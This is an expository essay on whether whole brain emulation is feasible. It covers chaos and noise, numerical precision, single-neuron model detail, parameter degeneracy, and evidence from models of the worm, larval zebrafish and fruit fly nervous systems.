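Lee's snowballing errors would rule out an emulation that had to predict what a person will do. In a chaotic system, a small error δ grows roughly as δe^(λt), where t is time and λ is a constant of the system. The time it takes to reach a larger size Δ is (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ). Making the initial error ten times smaller adds only a fixed amount of time, ln(10)/λ, however good the model already is, so no realistic precision would keep a model matching its original for long.

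But the brain's own noise grows in the same way. Two physically identical brains in identical rooms would gradually diverge, and neither would be a faulty copy of the other. This is why Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard requires only that an emulation follow a course the original brain might have taken. Shores (2011) makes a similar point about slot machines in *Misbehaving Machines*. Unpredictability is essential to a slot machine, so a faithful copy should arguably produce its own sequence of results rather than the original's.

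The weather comparison even helps the defenders of emulation. As a reader pointed out under Lee's first post, forecasters run a model several times from slightly different starting conditions, all consistent with the measurements. If it snows in three runs out of ten, they announce a 30 per cent chance of snow. No run can predict the weather on a given day next month, but the model's climate agrees well with the real one. An emulation likewise has to reproduce a person's habits, skills and range of likely reactions, but not exactly what the person would do on a given day.

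Chaos is therefore not an objection in itself, but systematic errors could be. Random errors in many synapses partly cancel out, but systematic errors add up. If every inhibitory synapse in a model were 2 per cent too weak, each error would be far smaller than the noise, but together they might push the network towards a seizure. Errors therefore have to be smaller than the noise in the behaviour of the whole brain as well as in its parts.

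### Analogue signals and limited precision

Voltages and chemical concentrations vary continuously, whereas a digital computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that the computer only needs enough precision to keep its rounding error smaller than the brain's own noise. A value stored in M bits has 2^M possible levels, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 log10(2^M) decibels, or 6 decibels per bit. In typical recordings of the electric field in brain tissue, firing neurons cause fluctuations on the order of millivolts and the background noise is tens of microvolts, a ratio of roughly 100 to 1, or 40 decibels. Seven bits would cover that range, and computers routinely use 32.

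Some quantities need more bits than this suggests, because rounding errors are not always random. Suppose a synapse grows stronger by a thousandth each time it is used, but the computer stores its strength in steps of a hundredth. Rounding to the nearest step then erases every change, so the synapse never gets stronger. Using more bits solves the problem, and so does rounding up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average change is correct.

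An ideal analogue machine with infinitely precise values could compute things that no Turing machine can. If the brain did this, the computability assumption would be false. But differences far smaller than the noise would have to affect the machine's results reliably, and Sandberg and Bostrom think it unlikely that any physical system could be that precise.

### Noise that does useful work

Hanson treats useful randomness as a rare exception, but Feng and Du think the brain works as well as it does because of its noise, irregularity and chaos. One of their examples is stochastic resonance, in which added noise helps a neuron respond to a signal too weak to make it fire alone. The signal and noise together sometimes cross the firing threshold, mostly when the signal is near its peak, so the spikes carry some information about the signal. Feng and Du say that the right amount of noise can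 make weak signals 10 to 100 times easier to detect. Shores adds what he calls an argument for noise, citing research in which analogue noise helped artificial neural networks learn by letting them explore different connection strengths.

Even if all of this is true, it doesn't rule out emulation on digital hardware. Feng and Du object that digital circuits eliminate noise, but the circuits only suppress it in their own components, and a program can add random numbers wherever the model needs them. Sandberg and Bostrom see no reason why stochastic resonance would fail with computer-generated noise, provided the sequence takes long enough to repeat. Feng and Du also point out that digital states fill none of a continuous space, much as separate points fill none of a line. That is true of any finite set of numbers, but the gaps don't affect behaviour if they are smaller than the noise.

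Shores has a better objection, about the kind of noise in the brain. It may be what physicists call 1/f noise, in which slow changes are larger than fast ones and each event has effects long afterwards. Following the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, he calls this randomness "wild" because extreme events are far more common than a bell curve would predict, and he doubts that a computer could easily imitate it. Programmers can generate 1/f noise, and the voltage of a real neuron cannot vary without limit. But a model that gave every synapse independent, bell-curve noise might have the right amount of noise and still behave wrongly. Experimenters would have to measure how the fluctuations are related to one another as well as how large they are.

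The defence fails if something that looks like noise is really a signal, because replacing it with random numbers would destroy information the brain uses. Sandberg and Bostrom know of no evidence for such signals, but they can't rule them out.

### One neuron can change behaviour

Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment by Houweling and Brecht (2008) to show that one neuron can influence an animal's decisions. The experiment used rats trained to report electrical stimulation of the barrel cortex, which handles touch from the whiskers. Knauer and Stüttgen (2019) likewise report, in *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks*, that activating one cortical neuron can measurably affect movement, perception and the state of the whole brain, and that nobody yet knows how.

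These results count against models that replace groups of neurons with averages, but not against models that include every neuron's spikes, because the extra spikes are signals in Hanson's sense and the model would contain them. The results raise a worry about finer detail only indirectly. When a neuron is close to its threshold, the random opening of one ion channel might determine whether it fires, so if one neuron can sway a decision, one channel can too. But this must happen in living brains all the time. A decision that depended on such a random event could have gone either way, and a model with the right amount of randomness would produce each outcome about as often as the brain would.

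Brains can also lose far more than one neuron and keep working. *Coexistence of state, choice, and sensory integration coding in barrel cortex LII/III* describes studies in which animals continued to respond to touch after experimenters destroyed the entire primary touch area. Researchers still dispute how many neurons it takes to trigger a learned response.

### A cut-off that may be too low

Lee argued in his second post that even if Hanson is right that brains keep signals apart from everything else, the separation might exist only at a level too detailed for any computer to handle. He used proteins as an example. Biologists know what proteins are made of and much of the relevant chemistry, yet computer scientists believe that predicting a protein's folded shape is NP-hard in general, which roughly means that no practical method solves every large case. Lee thought computers were unlikely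 to solve the problem for arbitrary proteins within our lifetimes, and that brains might be just as intractable.

The protein-folding example is out of date, because DeepMind's AlphaFold program has accurately predicted the shapes of a great many proteins since 2020. AlphaFold learned from known structures instead of simulating the folding process, so it doesn't show that molecular simulation is practical. An emulation would also avoid the problem of NP-hardness, because it would only have to update its parts one time step after another, not search for the best of many possible solutions. The work grows in proportion to the number of parts, connections and steps, which could still be far too much. Feng and Du say that a complete biophysical model of one neuron needs tens of thousands of variables, and that a whole brain would need more than any conceivable computer could handle. For 86 billion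 neurons, that is a few quadrillion variables, or on the order of 10 petabytes. Storing them is conceivable, but updating them fast enough is much harder.

Simulating the extra biology would take a lot of computation where the details are small, numerous and fast, but relatively little where they are slow. Calcium signals in glia take seconds or more, around a thousand times as long as a spike. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that if these signals matter, a model would need at least ten times as much storage, but it could update the glia much less often than the neurons. New neurons take more than a week to grow, so an emulation meant to run for only a few days could probably ignore their growth.

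Sandberg and Bostrom's claim that emulation would be infeasible without a cut-off at some scale is too strong. They reason that influences from below would keep changing what happens at whatever level the model represented, so the model's own rules could not determine its next state. But an emulation does not need strict causal closure, and it does not have to use the same level throughout, as Sandberg and Bostrom themselves say. If the chemistry of one kind of synapse could not be simplified, builders could model those synapses in molecular detail and keep the rest simple. The extra computation would depend on how many of those synapses there were.

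It would also be very hard to prove that no cut-off exists. An experiment can show that a particular level of detail leaves out something important, but the next level down might still be enough. Realistically, experiments could at most show that every level computers can simulate is inadequate, which would block emulation until computers could handle a finer one.

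## How much detail a model of one neuron needs

On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, level 4 models a neuron's spikes and level 5 models its ion channels. Experiments on single neurons can show what a level 4 model misses, and whether a model that needs less computation than level 5 could capture it.

### Four models of a neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire model treats a neuron as a capacitor with a leak. *Overview of Spiking Neural Network Learning Approaches and Their Computational Complexities* gives the equation as:

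C dV/dt = I(t) − g_L(V − E_L)

V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacitance, I(t) is the current arriving from synapses, g_L is how easily charge leaks out, and E_L is the resting voltage. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets V. Because the reset erases the effect of all earlier input, the basic model can't fire in bursts or gradually slow its firing under a steady input, as many real neurons do.

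The Izhikevich model adds a second variable, u, which tracks recovery from recent activity:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

Here v is the voltage in millivolts and time is in milliseconds. When v reaches 30, it drops to c and u rises by d. Different values of a, b, c and d produce steady firing, bursts or very fast firing. But u doesn't correspond to any particular ion channel, so a modeller can't use the equations to predict what would happen if a drug blocked a particular channel.

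Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley modelled the channels themselves in 1952, using measurements from the giant axon of the squid:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

The three terms after I are the sodium, potassium and leak currents. Each g is a maximum conductance (how easily current flows with every channel open), and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each follows dx/dt = α(V)(1 − x) − β(V)x, where α and β are opening and closing rates that depend on voltage. The equations produce the spike, so it needs no separate rule. A rise in voltage opens the m gates, sodium flows in and the voltage rises further, until the slower h gates shut and the n gates let potassium out. Modellers can add other channels in the same form. But the model leaves out the neuron's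 shape, because it uses one voltage for the whole cell.

A compartment model gives each segment of the neuron its own equation of this kind, plus a term for the current from neighbouring segments, Σ g_ij(V_j − V_i). Most of these models leave out the random opening of single channels and nearly all of the cell's internal chemistry, and they hold the number of channels constant.

Synapse models also vary in detail. The simplest adds a fixed jump to V whenever a spike arrives. A more realistic one uses a conductance that rises and decays at a speed that depends on the receptor. AMPA receptors, which respond to the excitatory neurotransmitter glutamate, close within a few milliseconds. NMDA receptors also respond to glutamate but stay open for tens of milliseconds, and they pass much current only if the membrane around them is already excited. Neighbouring NMDA synapses therefore strengthen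 each other's effect, which a simple sum of inputs can't reproduce.

### Predicting the spikes of recorded neurons

Teeter, Iyer and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types*, fitted five versions of the leaky integrate-and-fire model to 645 neurons from the visual cortex of mice. Experimenters at the Allen Institute for Brain Science had injected fluctuating currents into each cell body, repeating the same current several times. The researchers fitted the models using some of the currents and tested them on a new one.

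They scored each model by how much of the variance in spike times it explained, at a resolution of 10 milliseconds. They then divided that share by how well the neuron's responses to repeats of the same input predicted one another. A score of 100 per cent therefore means that the model predicts a response as well as the neuron's other responses to that input do, which is a single-cell version of reaching the noise floor.

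| Version of the model | Variables | All neurons | Inhibitory | Excitatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1 | 70.2% | 74.7% | 68.0% |
| With measured reset rules | 2 | 67.7% | 73.6% | 65.2% |
| With currents that follow each spike | 3 | 72.4% | 80.7% | 67.5% |
| With both | 4 | 75.9% | 83.3% | 72.0% |
| With both and a threshold that adapts | 5 | 77.6% | 84.1% | 74.8% |

These are medians, and the versions with reset rules cover only about 250 of the neurons because the rest lacked the necessary recordings. Inhibitory cells marked by the protein parvalbumin were so regular that even the simplest model scored 93 per cent. Adding realism did not always help. The reset rules came directly from measurements and brought the model's voltage between spikes closer to the real neuron's, but on their own they made its spike times less accurate.

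The scores probably overstate how accurate point neurons are, because the experiment injected current directly into the cell body. In a living brain, most input arrives at synapses on the dendrites, so the experiment bypassed any processing that happens there. The missing 22 per cent would also do more harm in a network if it were systematic rather than random.

Gouwens, Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models for diverse cortical neuron types*, built compartment models of 170 neurons from the same database. They traced each cell's dendrites under a microscope and used a genetic algorithm to search for ion channel densities that reproduced 12 features of the cell's response to one steady current, such as spike width and firing rate. In the median model, the features were on average 0.59 standard deviations from the recorded values.

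A model that fit one current well did not always fit others. Many early models matched the training current well but, unlike the real cells, stopped firing when the current was stronger, so Gouwens and colleagues had to add a penalty for this to the search. The finished models did fairly well on noisy and slowly rising currents, though some that closely fit the training current predicted spikes badly under noise. Even these models reveal little about dendrites, because they have voltage-gated channels only in the cell body.

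Recordings from networks, where neurons get their natural inputs, give some support to simple models. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, fitted neurons from several brain regions and species with a model that adds up the effect of each input and ignores combinations. The model explained most of the variability in the neurons' activity, and Lynn concludes that simple artificial neurons describe most real ones well, despite their intricate biology. This is good evidence about typical activity but weaker evidence about cause and effect, because a model can predict a neuron from its neighbours' activity without containing the right mechanism. The variability the model misses might also include responses to rare combinations of inputs that dendrites are good at detecting.

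### Copying a detailed neuron with a neural network

To measure what dendrites add, Beniaguev, Segev and London asked how large an artificial neural network has to be to imitate one neuron (*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, 2020). They imitated an existing compartment model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, with 12 kinds of ion channel in its dendrites. They sent random spikes to synapses all over the dendrites and trained the network to predict whether the model neuron would fire in each millisecond.

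They first tried the method on a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, and a network with a single hidden unit was enough. It had an AUC of 0.997, which is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random millisecond with a spike than to one without. They searched thoroughly but found no ordinary fully connected network that fitted the layer 5 neuron well. A network that also processed the input over time succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels each. Its AUC was 0.991, and it explained 94.6 per cent of the variance in the voltage at the cell body.

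Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors. When the researchers removed the NMDA currents from the target, one hidden layer of 128 units fitted it just as well. A single dendritic branch with nine NMDA synapses needed only four units. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that the full neuron needs five to eight layers. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary by the researchers' own institute, gives the requirement as about 600 to 900 artificial point neurons.

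The network was trained to imitate a model of a neuron, so the result measures how hard that model is to imitate, and the model could be wrong about real dendrites in either direction. Beniaguev and colleagues also call the network's size an upper bound, since a smaller network might exist that their training failed to find. The inputs were random, and ELSC leaves open which of these capabilities brains use. The result therefore does not mean that a brain does the work of 900 times as many point neurons as it has cells.

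The experiment is still evidence against the plain point neuron. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) reports that leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, with or without adaptation, do not fully reproduce the detailed model's behaviour. An accurate copy needed many more internal memory variables than simple neuron models usually have.

But the trained network is also evidence that an emulation could do without most of the compartments. It ran several orders of magnitude faster than the compartment model. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) kept one compartment with realistic channels for the cell body and trained a small network to supply the current from the missing dendrites. Like the first network, this hybrid was compared with a model rather than a real neuron. It closely matched a fully detailed model of a neuron from the hippocampus and ran up to 10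 times faster.

The numbers inside a trained substitute don't correspond to ion channels, so if a neuromodulator closes some of a neuron's potassium channels, the modeller has no matching number to change and has to train the network again. A trained substitute could therefore be used in an emulation only where nothing changes the neuron's ion channels.

### Different parts, similar behaviour

A compartment model has dozens of adjustable values, and experimenters can rarely measure them all in one cell. Whether they need to measure every value depends partly on degeneracy, in which different combinations of parts produce the same behaviour.

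Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied degeneracy in a small circuit that lobsters use to move food through the stomach. Its neurons fire bursts in a fixed order, called the pyloric rhythm. The researchers simplified the circuit to three model cells joined by seven synapses. They chose five or six versions of each cell and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage almost fixed. They then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

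About 20 per cent of the circuits fired in the right order. The researchers then applied a stricter test, based on 15 measurements from recordings of 99 lobsters, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total, all 15 fell within the lobsters' range. These circuits included every combination of cells, and six of the seven synapses could take any of the strengths tested. The seventh almost always had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters.

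Later work found the same in other models. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94 per cent of the allowed range across model circuits with very similar pyloric rhythms. *Higher-order interactions in neuronal function* reports 110,128 different models of a layer 5 pyramidal cell that matched one average set of recordings within the chosen tolerance.

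In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of model circuits can show how real ones are built, because the models could tolerate variation that never occurs in animals. But Prinz and colleagues also cite measurements in which conductances in the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals, so at least some of the variation is real.

Degeneracy helps emulation because it suggests that exact values often don't matter. If one lobster can make the rhythm with a synapse ten times stronger than another's, an error of a few per cent in a model is unlikely to ruin the rhythm. But the values still have to be balanced against one another, since 98 per cent of the combinations failed the stricter test. A model that averaged each value across many animals could fail even though all of them were healthy.

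Degeneracy also makes emulation harder, because the correct values can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Somebody who recorded only the rhythm couldn't tell which of hundreds of thousands of circuits produced it. The choice matters because circuits that behave alike under normal conditions often behave differently when conditions change. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* describes crustacean circuits with nearly identical rhythms that "crash" in different ways at extreme temperatures. In *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes*, model neurons that behave alike at one potassium concentration can behave quite differently at another, although some still behave alike.

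An emulation's operators would control its simulated temperature, so extreme temperatures are not much of a concern. Neuromodulators are a bigger concern because their levels change throughout the day in every living brain. A model fitted to a calm animal might match it perfectly but fail to match the same animal when it is frightened. Prinz and colleagues suggest that requiring a circuit to work under several neuromodulators would reduce the number of acceptable parameter sets.

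Disturbing a circuit on purpose is therefore one way to find the right values. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes injecting current into a network of rhythmic neurons. The resulting shifts in timing reveal how strongly the individual neurons are connected. Which values an experimenter measures also matters. The title of *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* states the main finding of another modelling study. If that finding holds more widely, the balance of ion channels inside each cell would need more careful measurement than the strengths of the synapses.

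### The contested ingredients

Several features of real brains are missing from most large models. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is hard to decide what data to collect first without knowing which of these features matter. For most of them, there is good evidence that removing the feature changes something, but much less evidence about how finely a model has to represent it.

Dendritic spikes are local electrical pulses that start in a dendrite and may never reach the cell body. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes human neurons whose dendrites produce a calcium spike in response to either of two inputs but not to both together. This is XOR, a logical operation that no unit can perform if it only adds up its inputs and applies a threshold. The review also gives model estimates that a human neuron in the upper cortex can produce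 about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 for a rat neuron. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA currents from their target neuron, inputs to its most distant branches almost stopped affecting its output. An emulation of the cortex probably has to include dendritic spikes in some form. It may not need many compartments, since *Dendrites and Efficiency* cites work by Poirazi and Mel in which a two-layer network, with one layer for the dendrites and one for the cell body, predicted a pyramidal neuron's firing rate.

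The case for including neuromodulators is at least as strong. The lobster's circuit produces many different rhythms depending on which modulators are present, even though its wiring stays the same, so a model with fixed properties could reproduce only one of them. Modelling modulators adds little computation if a single concentration for each small region of tissue is accurate enough. But in *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a Scientific American extract from his book on connectomes, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung warns that molecules diffusing through the cramped spaces between neurons might need complex models. He thinks people might have to abandon the connectome as the basis for uploading if such signals outside synapses turned out to be critical.

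The best evidence on glia comes from young zebrafish. In *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior* (2019), Mu and colleagues put the fish in a virtual environment that stopped responding to their swimming. After tens of seconds, the fish gave up for a while. Calcium built up in certain glia with each failed attempt, and the researchers destroyed or activated cells to show that these glia caused the fish to stop swimming. A model of that brain without glia would get the behaviour wrong. But the signal took many seconds to build up, so a slowly changing variable for each cell or group of cells might be enough to model it.

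Gap junctions are channels that join two neurons directly and let current flow between them without a neurotransmitter. In the cortex they mostly connect inhibitory neurons. *Synchronous Activity of Inhibitory Networks in Neocortex Requires Electrical Synapses Containing Connexin36* (Deans et al., 2001) found that in mice without connexin36, the protein that forms most of these junctions, inhibitory neurons lost nearly all of their electrical coupling and fired less synchronously. Gap junctions are easy to model, since the equation is the same as for two neighbouring compartments, but they are hard to find because they are small and easy to miss in the electron microscope images used for connectomes.

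Neurons can also affect each other without contact, through the electric fields around them, rather like the unconnected cells in Thompson's chip. In *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons* (2011), Anastassiou and colleagues applied weak fields to slices of rat cortex. The fields changed the voltage inside neurons by less than half a millivolt but still shifted the timing of their spikes, especially when the fields varied slowly. A model without fields would therefore get some spike times wrong in a slice. There is less evidence that leaving out fields would change how an animal behaves than there is for any of the other features.

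Finally, some memories might be stored in molecules in a way that the size and position of synapses do not reveal. *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (Johansson and colleagues, 2014) describes training single neurons in the cerebellum of ferrets. The researchers stimulated the fibres leading to a cell and, after a fixed delay, gave it a second signal. The cell learned to pause its firing at the right moment, although the input contained no information about the delay, and still did so when the researchers blocked the surrounding inhibitory neurons. A single number for the strength of each synapse cannot store such a delay. The experiment doesn't show which molecules store it, or whether cells outside the cerebellum have the same ability. For an emulation of a particular person, this may be the most serious item on the list, because a scan that missed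 the molecules would lose whatever they stored.

### Reading function from structure

Nobody could inject test currents into every neuron in a human brain and record the responses, so emulation depends on inferring from a scan how cells and synapses behave.

Seung's solution is to sort neurons into types. Neurons of one type presumably have similar channels in similar places, so researchers could model each type once and use that model for every cell of the type in every brain. Almost all the information unique to a person would then be in the connectome. He points out that this would not work for the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose 300 or so neurons belong to about 100 types, so nearly every neuron needs its own model.

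The Allen Institute's data suggest that a neuron's type is a useful but incomplete guide to its electrical behaviour. Gouwens and colleagues sorted neurons into four broad classes by electrical behaviour alone. They were right 79 per cent of the time overall and 91 per cent for pyramidal cells, but only 50 per cent for one class of inhibitory cells. Part of the overlap arises because each class contains a mix of cells, and finer types might be more uniform. They might still vary, though, because the severalfold differences in lobster neurons were between examples of the same identified neuron in different animals.

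A scan shows a neuron's shape well, but Arnaudon, Reva and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling morpho-electrophysiological variability of neurons with detailed biophysical models*, found that differences in shape among layer 5 pyramidal cells were not enough to reproduce the differences in their electrical behaviour. Gene activity could supply some of the missing information. *Combined statistical-biophysical modeling links ion channel genes to physiology* (Bernaerts, Deistler and colleagues, 2025) connects the genes for ion channels to the electrical properties of neurons in the mouse motor cortex.

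Synapses look more promising. In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021), Holler and colleagues recorded from pairs of connected pyramidal neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then used an electron microscope to find the synapses between them. The strength of a connection rose in proportion to the size of its synapses. If this holds generally, a scan that measures synapses could be used to assign each one a strength without an impossible number of recordings. However, the result covers only one kind of connection in one area of the mouse brain. The synapses also had at least 2.7 neurotransmitter release sites on average, so a model with one site per synapse would get the variability of transmission wrong.

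A synapse's size also doesn't indicate which receptors it has or how its strength changes with use. Zanichelli and colleagues see expansion microscopy as a way to fill some of these gaps. It swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show single synapses, and it keeps in place molecular labels that can identify receptors and other proteins.

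## What models of whole nervous systems have reproduced

The most direct way to find out how much detail an emulation needs is to model a whole nervous system and compare the model with the living animal, because tests on single neurons can't show whether a missing detail would change what the animal does. This is currently practical only for worms, young fish and flies. Zanichelli and colleagues scored published models of several species from 0 to 3 on ten aspects of realism, and no model did well on all ten.

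### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. In 1986, after 15 years of work, the biologist John White and colleagues published its connectome, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles. A home computer can easily run a network of that size. Yet nobody has built a model that reproduces everything the worm does, including searching for food, finding its preferred temperature and learning to avoid smells it associates with harm.

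The connectome of the worm *C. elegans* doesn't show what each connection does, including whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell. *Explanatory power of C elegans neural models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that explanations of the worm's movement based on such models are therefore weak and highly uncertain. Most of the worm's neurons probably signal with voltages that rise and fall gradually rather than with spikes, so a modeller can't use a simple threshold rule and needs to know how each cell responds to its input. Experimenters have directly measured only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, so modellers have had to use values from similar channels in other species.

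In *Why is There No Successful Whole Brain Simulation (Yet)?*, Stiefel and Brooks (2019) list this shortage of measurements among four reasons why large brain simulations have explained so little about behaviour. They review two of the best-understood nervous systems, the worm's and the one that controls a crab's stomach. Another reason they give is that most attempts to simulate a mammal's brain lack a clear hypothesis. An emulation project could answer this criticism by testing the hypothesis that its level of detail is enough, but only if the builders say in advance what result would prove them wrong.

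Many of the worm's signals also bypass its synapses. Its genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids that neurons release and that can act on cells they don't touch. Researchers have identified 461 pairs of neuropeptides and receptors. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the others, and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those the connectome predicted. Many of the fast effects depended on the type of vesicle that releases neuropeptides, which suggests that neuropeptides can act quickly as well as slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every simulation of the worm leaves neuropeptides out.

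The 1986 map is also a composite of five animals, one of them a larva and one a male. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms and found that 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. This variation probably isn't the main obstacle, since worms with different wiring still behave in much the same way.

Modellers have usually filled gaps in the data by fitting. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* describes an early project that used machine learning to find values for each neuron that made the simulated worm respond to a poke like a real one. Different sets of values can produce the same response, so the fitted values may not match those in a real worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, instead tried to build its model up from ion channels to muscles. Its virtual worm can crawl,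 but signals pass only from the nervous system to the body, so the worm can't react to its surroundings.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, added the missing feedback. It has 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. The body has 96 muscles and moves through simulated fluid. The researchers checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and assigned values to the others by grouping cells with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons resembled those recorded in real worms. The virtual worm crawls towards food in a realistic zigzag. BAAIWorm is more detailed than any other animal model in this section, but it covers fewer than half the worm's neurons and one kind of behaviour. The adjustment didn't strictly require each synapse's effect to match its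 neuron's neurotransmitter, so the model may produce the right correlations even if some synapses excite cells they should inhibit, or the reverse.

Simeon and colleagues (2024) instead ignored the biology and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the next moment of activity from the previous ones. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. The researchers extrapolated from how the error fell as they added data, and estimated that predicting about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

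### Larval zebrafish

A week-old zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent brain, so a microscope can record activity across most of it at once. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) turned one such recording into a public test of how well models predict neural activity.

The researchers held a six-day-old fish's head still, projected moving patterns around it and let its attempts to swim control how the patterns moved. The fish's neurons contained a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell. Over two hours and nine kinds of visual display, the microscope took 7,879 images of the brain, one every 0.9 seconds, and software picked out 71,721 neurons. A model receives either 4 images or 256, which is about 4 seconds or 4 minutes of activity, and has to predict the next 32, or about half a minute. Its score is the mean absolute error:

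MAE = (1/N) Σ |predicted activity − recorded activity|

N is the number of neurons. Lueckmann and colleagues average the score over many starting times and calculate it separately for each step ahead.

Five trained models mostly predicted a fish's neural activity better than two simple rules did, but not always by much. One rule repeats each neuron's recent average, and the other repeats its average response to whatever the fish is seeing. With 4 seconds of activity as input, only 53 of 120 training runs beat the second rule at predicting the last of 32 time steps. The best model for short inputs predicted the microscope video rather than the activity of separate neurons. With 4 minutes of input, the differences between most models almost disappeared, and a model that predicted each neuron only from its own past did about as well as any.

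Later work has reduced the computation needed for good predictions, but shows little sign of making them more accurate. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes an automated search for better models. One of the models it found was competitive with other models that use lists of neurons, but did not beat the video model. *Aster* (2026) describes another automated search, which matched the best human-built model's error of 0.0182 when predicting one step ahead from short inputs, using 190 times less computation. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports a next-step error below 0.02, but on different recordings that were processed differently, so the two errors can't be compared.

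Lueckmann and colleagues point out that the noise floor for this test is unknown, so nobody knows how close 0.0182 is to the best possible score. A model can also have a low average error while predicting unrealistic activity. If a neuron might either fire strongly or stay silent, a prediction in between can score well even though the neuron never fires at that level.

ZAPBench doesn't yet test how much detail an emulation needs. It accepts any kind of model, and the best-scoring models contain no synapses or ion channels, so they are simulations in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. The recording is also too slow to show individual spikes. Most of the fast effects of one neuron on another happen between images, so the success of models that treat each neuron separately doesn't show that connections are unimportant.

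The test will become more useful when the wiring is available. After the recording, the researchers scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope finely enough to show synapses, and specialists are now correcting the automated tracing. The fish will be the first vertebrate with both a whole-brain recording and a whole-brain connectome. Researchers could then measure how much the real wiring helps by comparing two otherwise identical models, one with the real wiring and one with a scrambled version. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an encouraging result on a smaller scale, in which a model based on a partial connectome accurately predicted activity in the fish brain circuit that holds the eyes in position.

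### The fruit fly

The best evidence that a very simple model can be useful comes from the adult fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled 127,400 neurons from the connectome of one fly's brain as identical leaky integrate-and-fire units. When a neuron fires, it changes the voltage of each neuron it connects to in proportion to the number of synapses between them. Whether the voltage rises or falls depends on the neurotransmitter that software had already predicted for the firing neuron. The researchers took nearly all the other values from earlier work on flies. They adjusted only the strength of a single synapse, which they kept the same across the whole brain.

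The model leaves out neuron shape, gap junctions, neuropeptides, differences between receptors, hunger and learning. It also has no spontaneous activity, so its neurons are silent until the researchers stimulate some of them.

The researchers first stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons. In a hungry fly, sugar makes the proboscis (the tube-like mouthpart) extend, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts its largest segment. MN9 fired in the model too. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, keeping the same overall distribution, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 shuffled versions. The result therefore depended on the fly's actual wiring, not just on the size of the network.

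Shiu and colleagues then compared the model's predictions with experiments on living flies, some from earlier work and some new. In the new ones, they often used light to switch chosen neurons on or off. The model correctly predicted that all ten cell types already known to take part in feeding would respond to sugar, and that eight of them could trigger MN9. Of the six neurons it predicted were necessary for the response to water, five were. It also correctly predicted that a poorly understood group of taste neurons would discourage feeding but would not stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Recordings from a separate circuit, for cleaning the antennae, confirmed the model's prediction that one group of touch neurons would strongly activate a particular cell and another group would not, even though both connect to it directly.

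Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91 per cent agreed with experiment. Futurism, however, wrote that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy, and the same figure appears in a company announcement that Human Progress reposted in *The first multi-behavior brain upload*. The 95 per cent figure probably comes from one part of the study, in which the researchers activated 106 cell types one at a time and watched whether the proboscis extended.

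| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95 per cent. But most cell types had no effect, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right 87 per cent of the time. More informatively, the model identified 10 of the 14 cell types that did have an effect, with only one false alarm. Its accuracy on predictions outside this experiment was lower, at 84 per cent. All these figures concern specific yes-or-no questions, mostly about feeding, and do not measure how closely the model matches a fly's behaviour in general.

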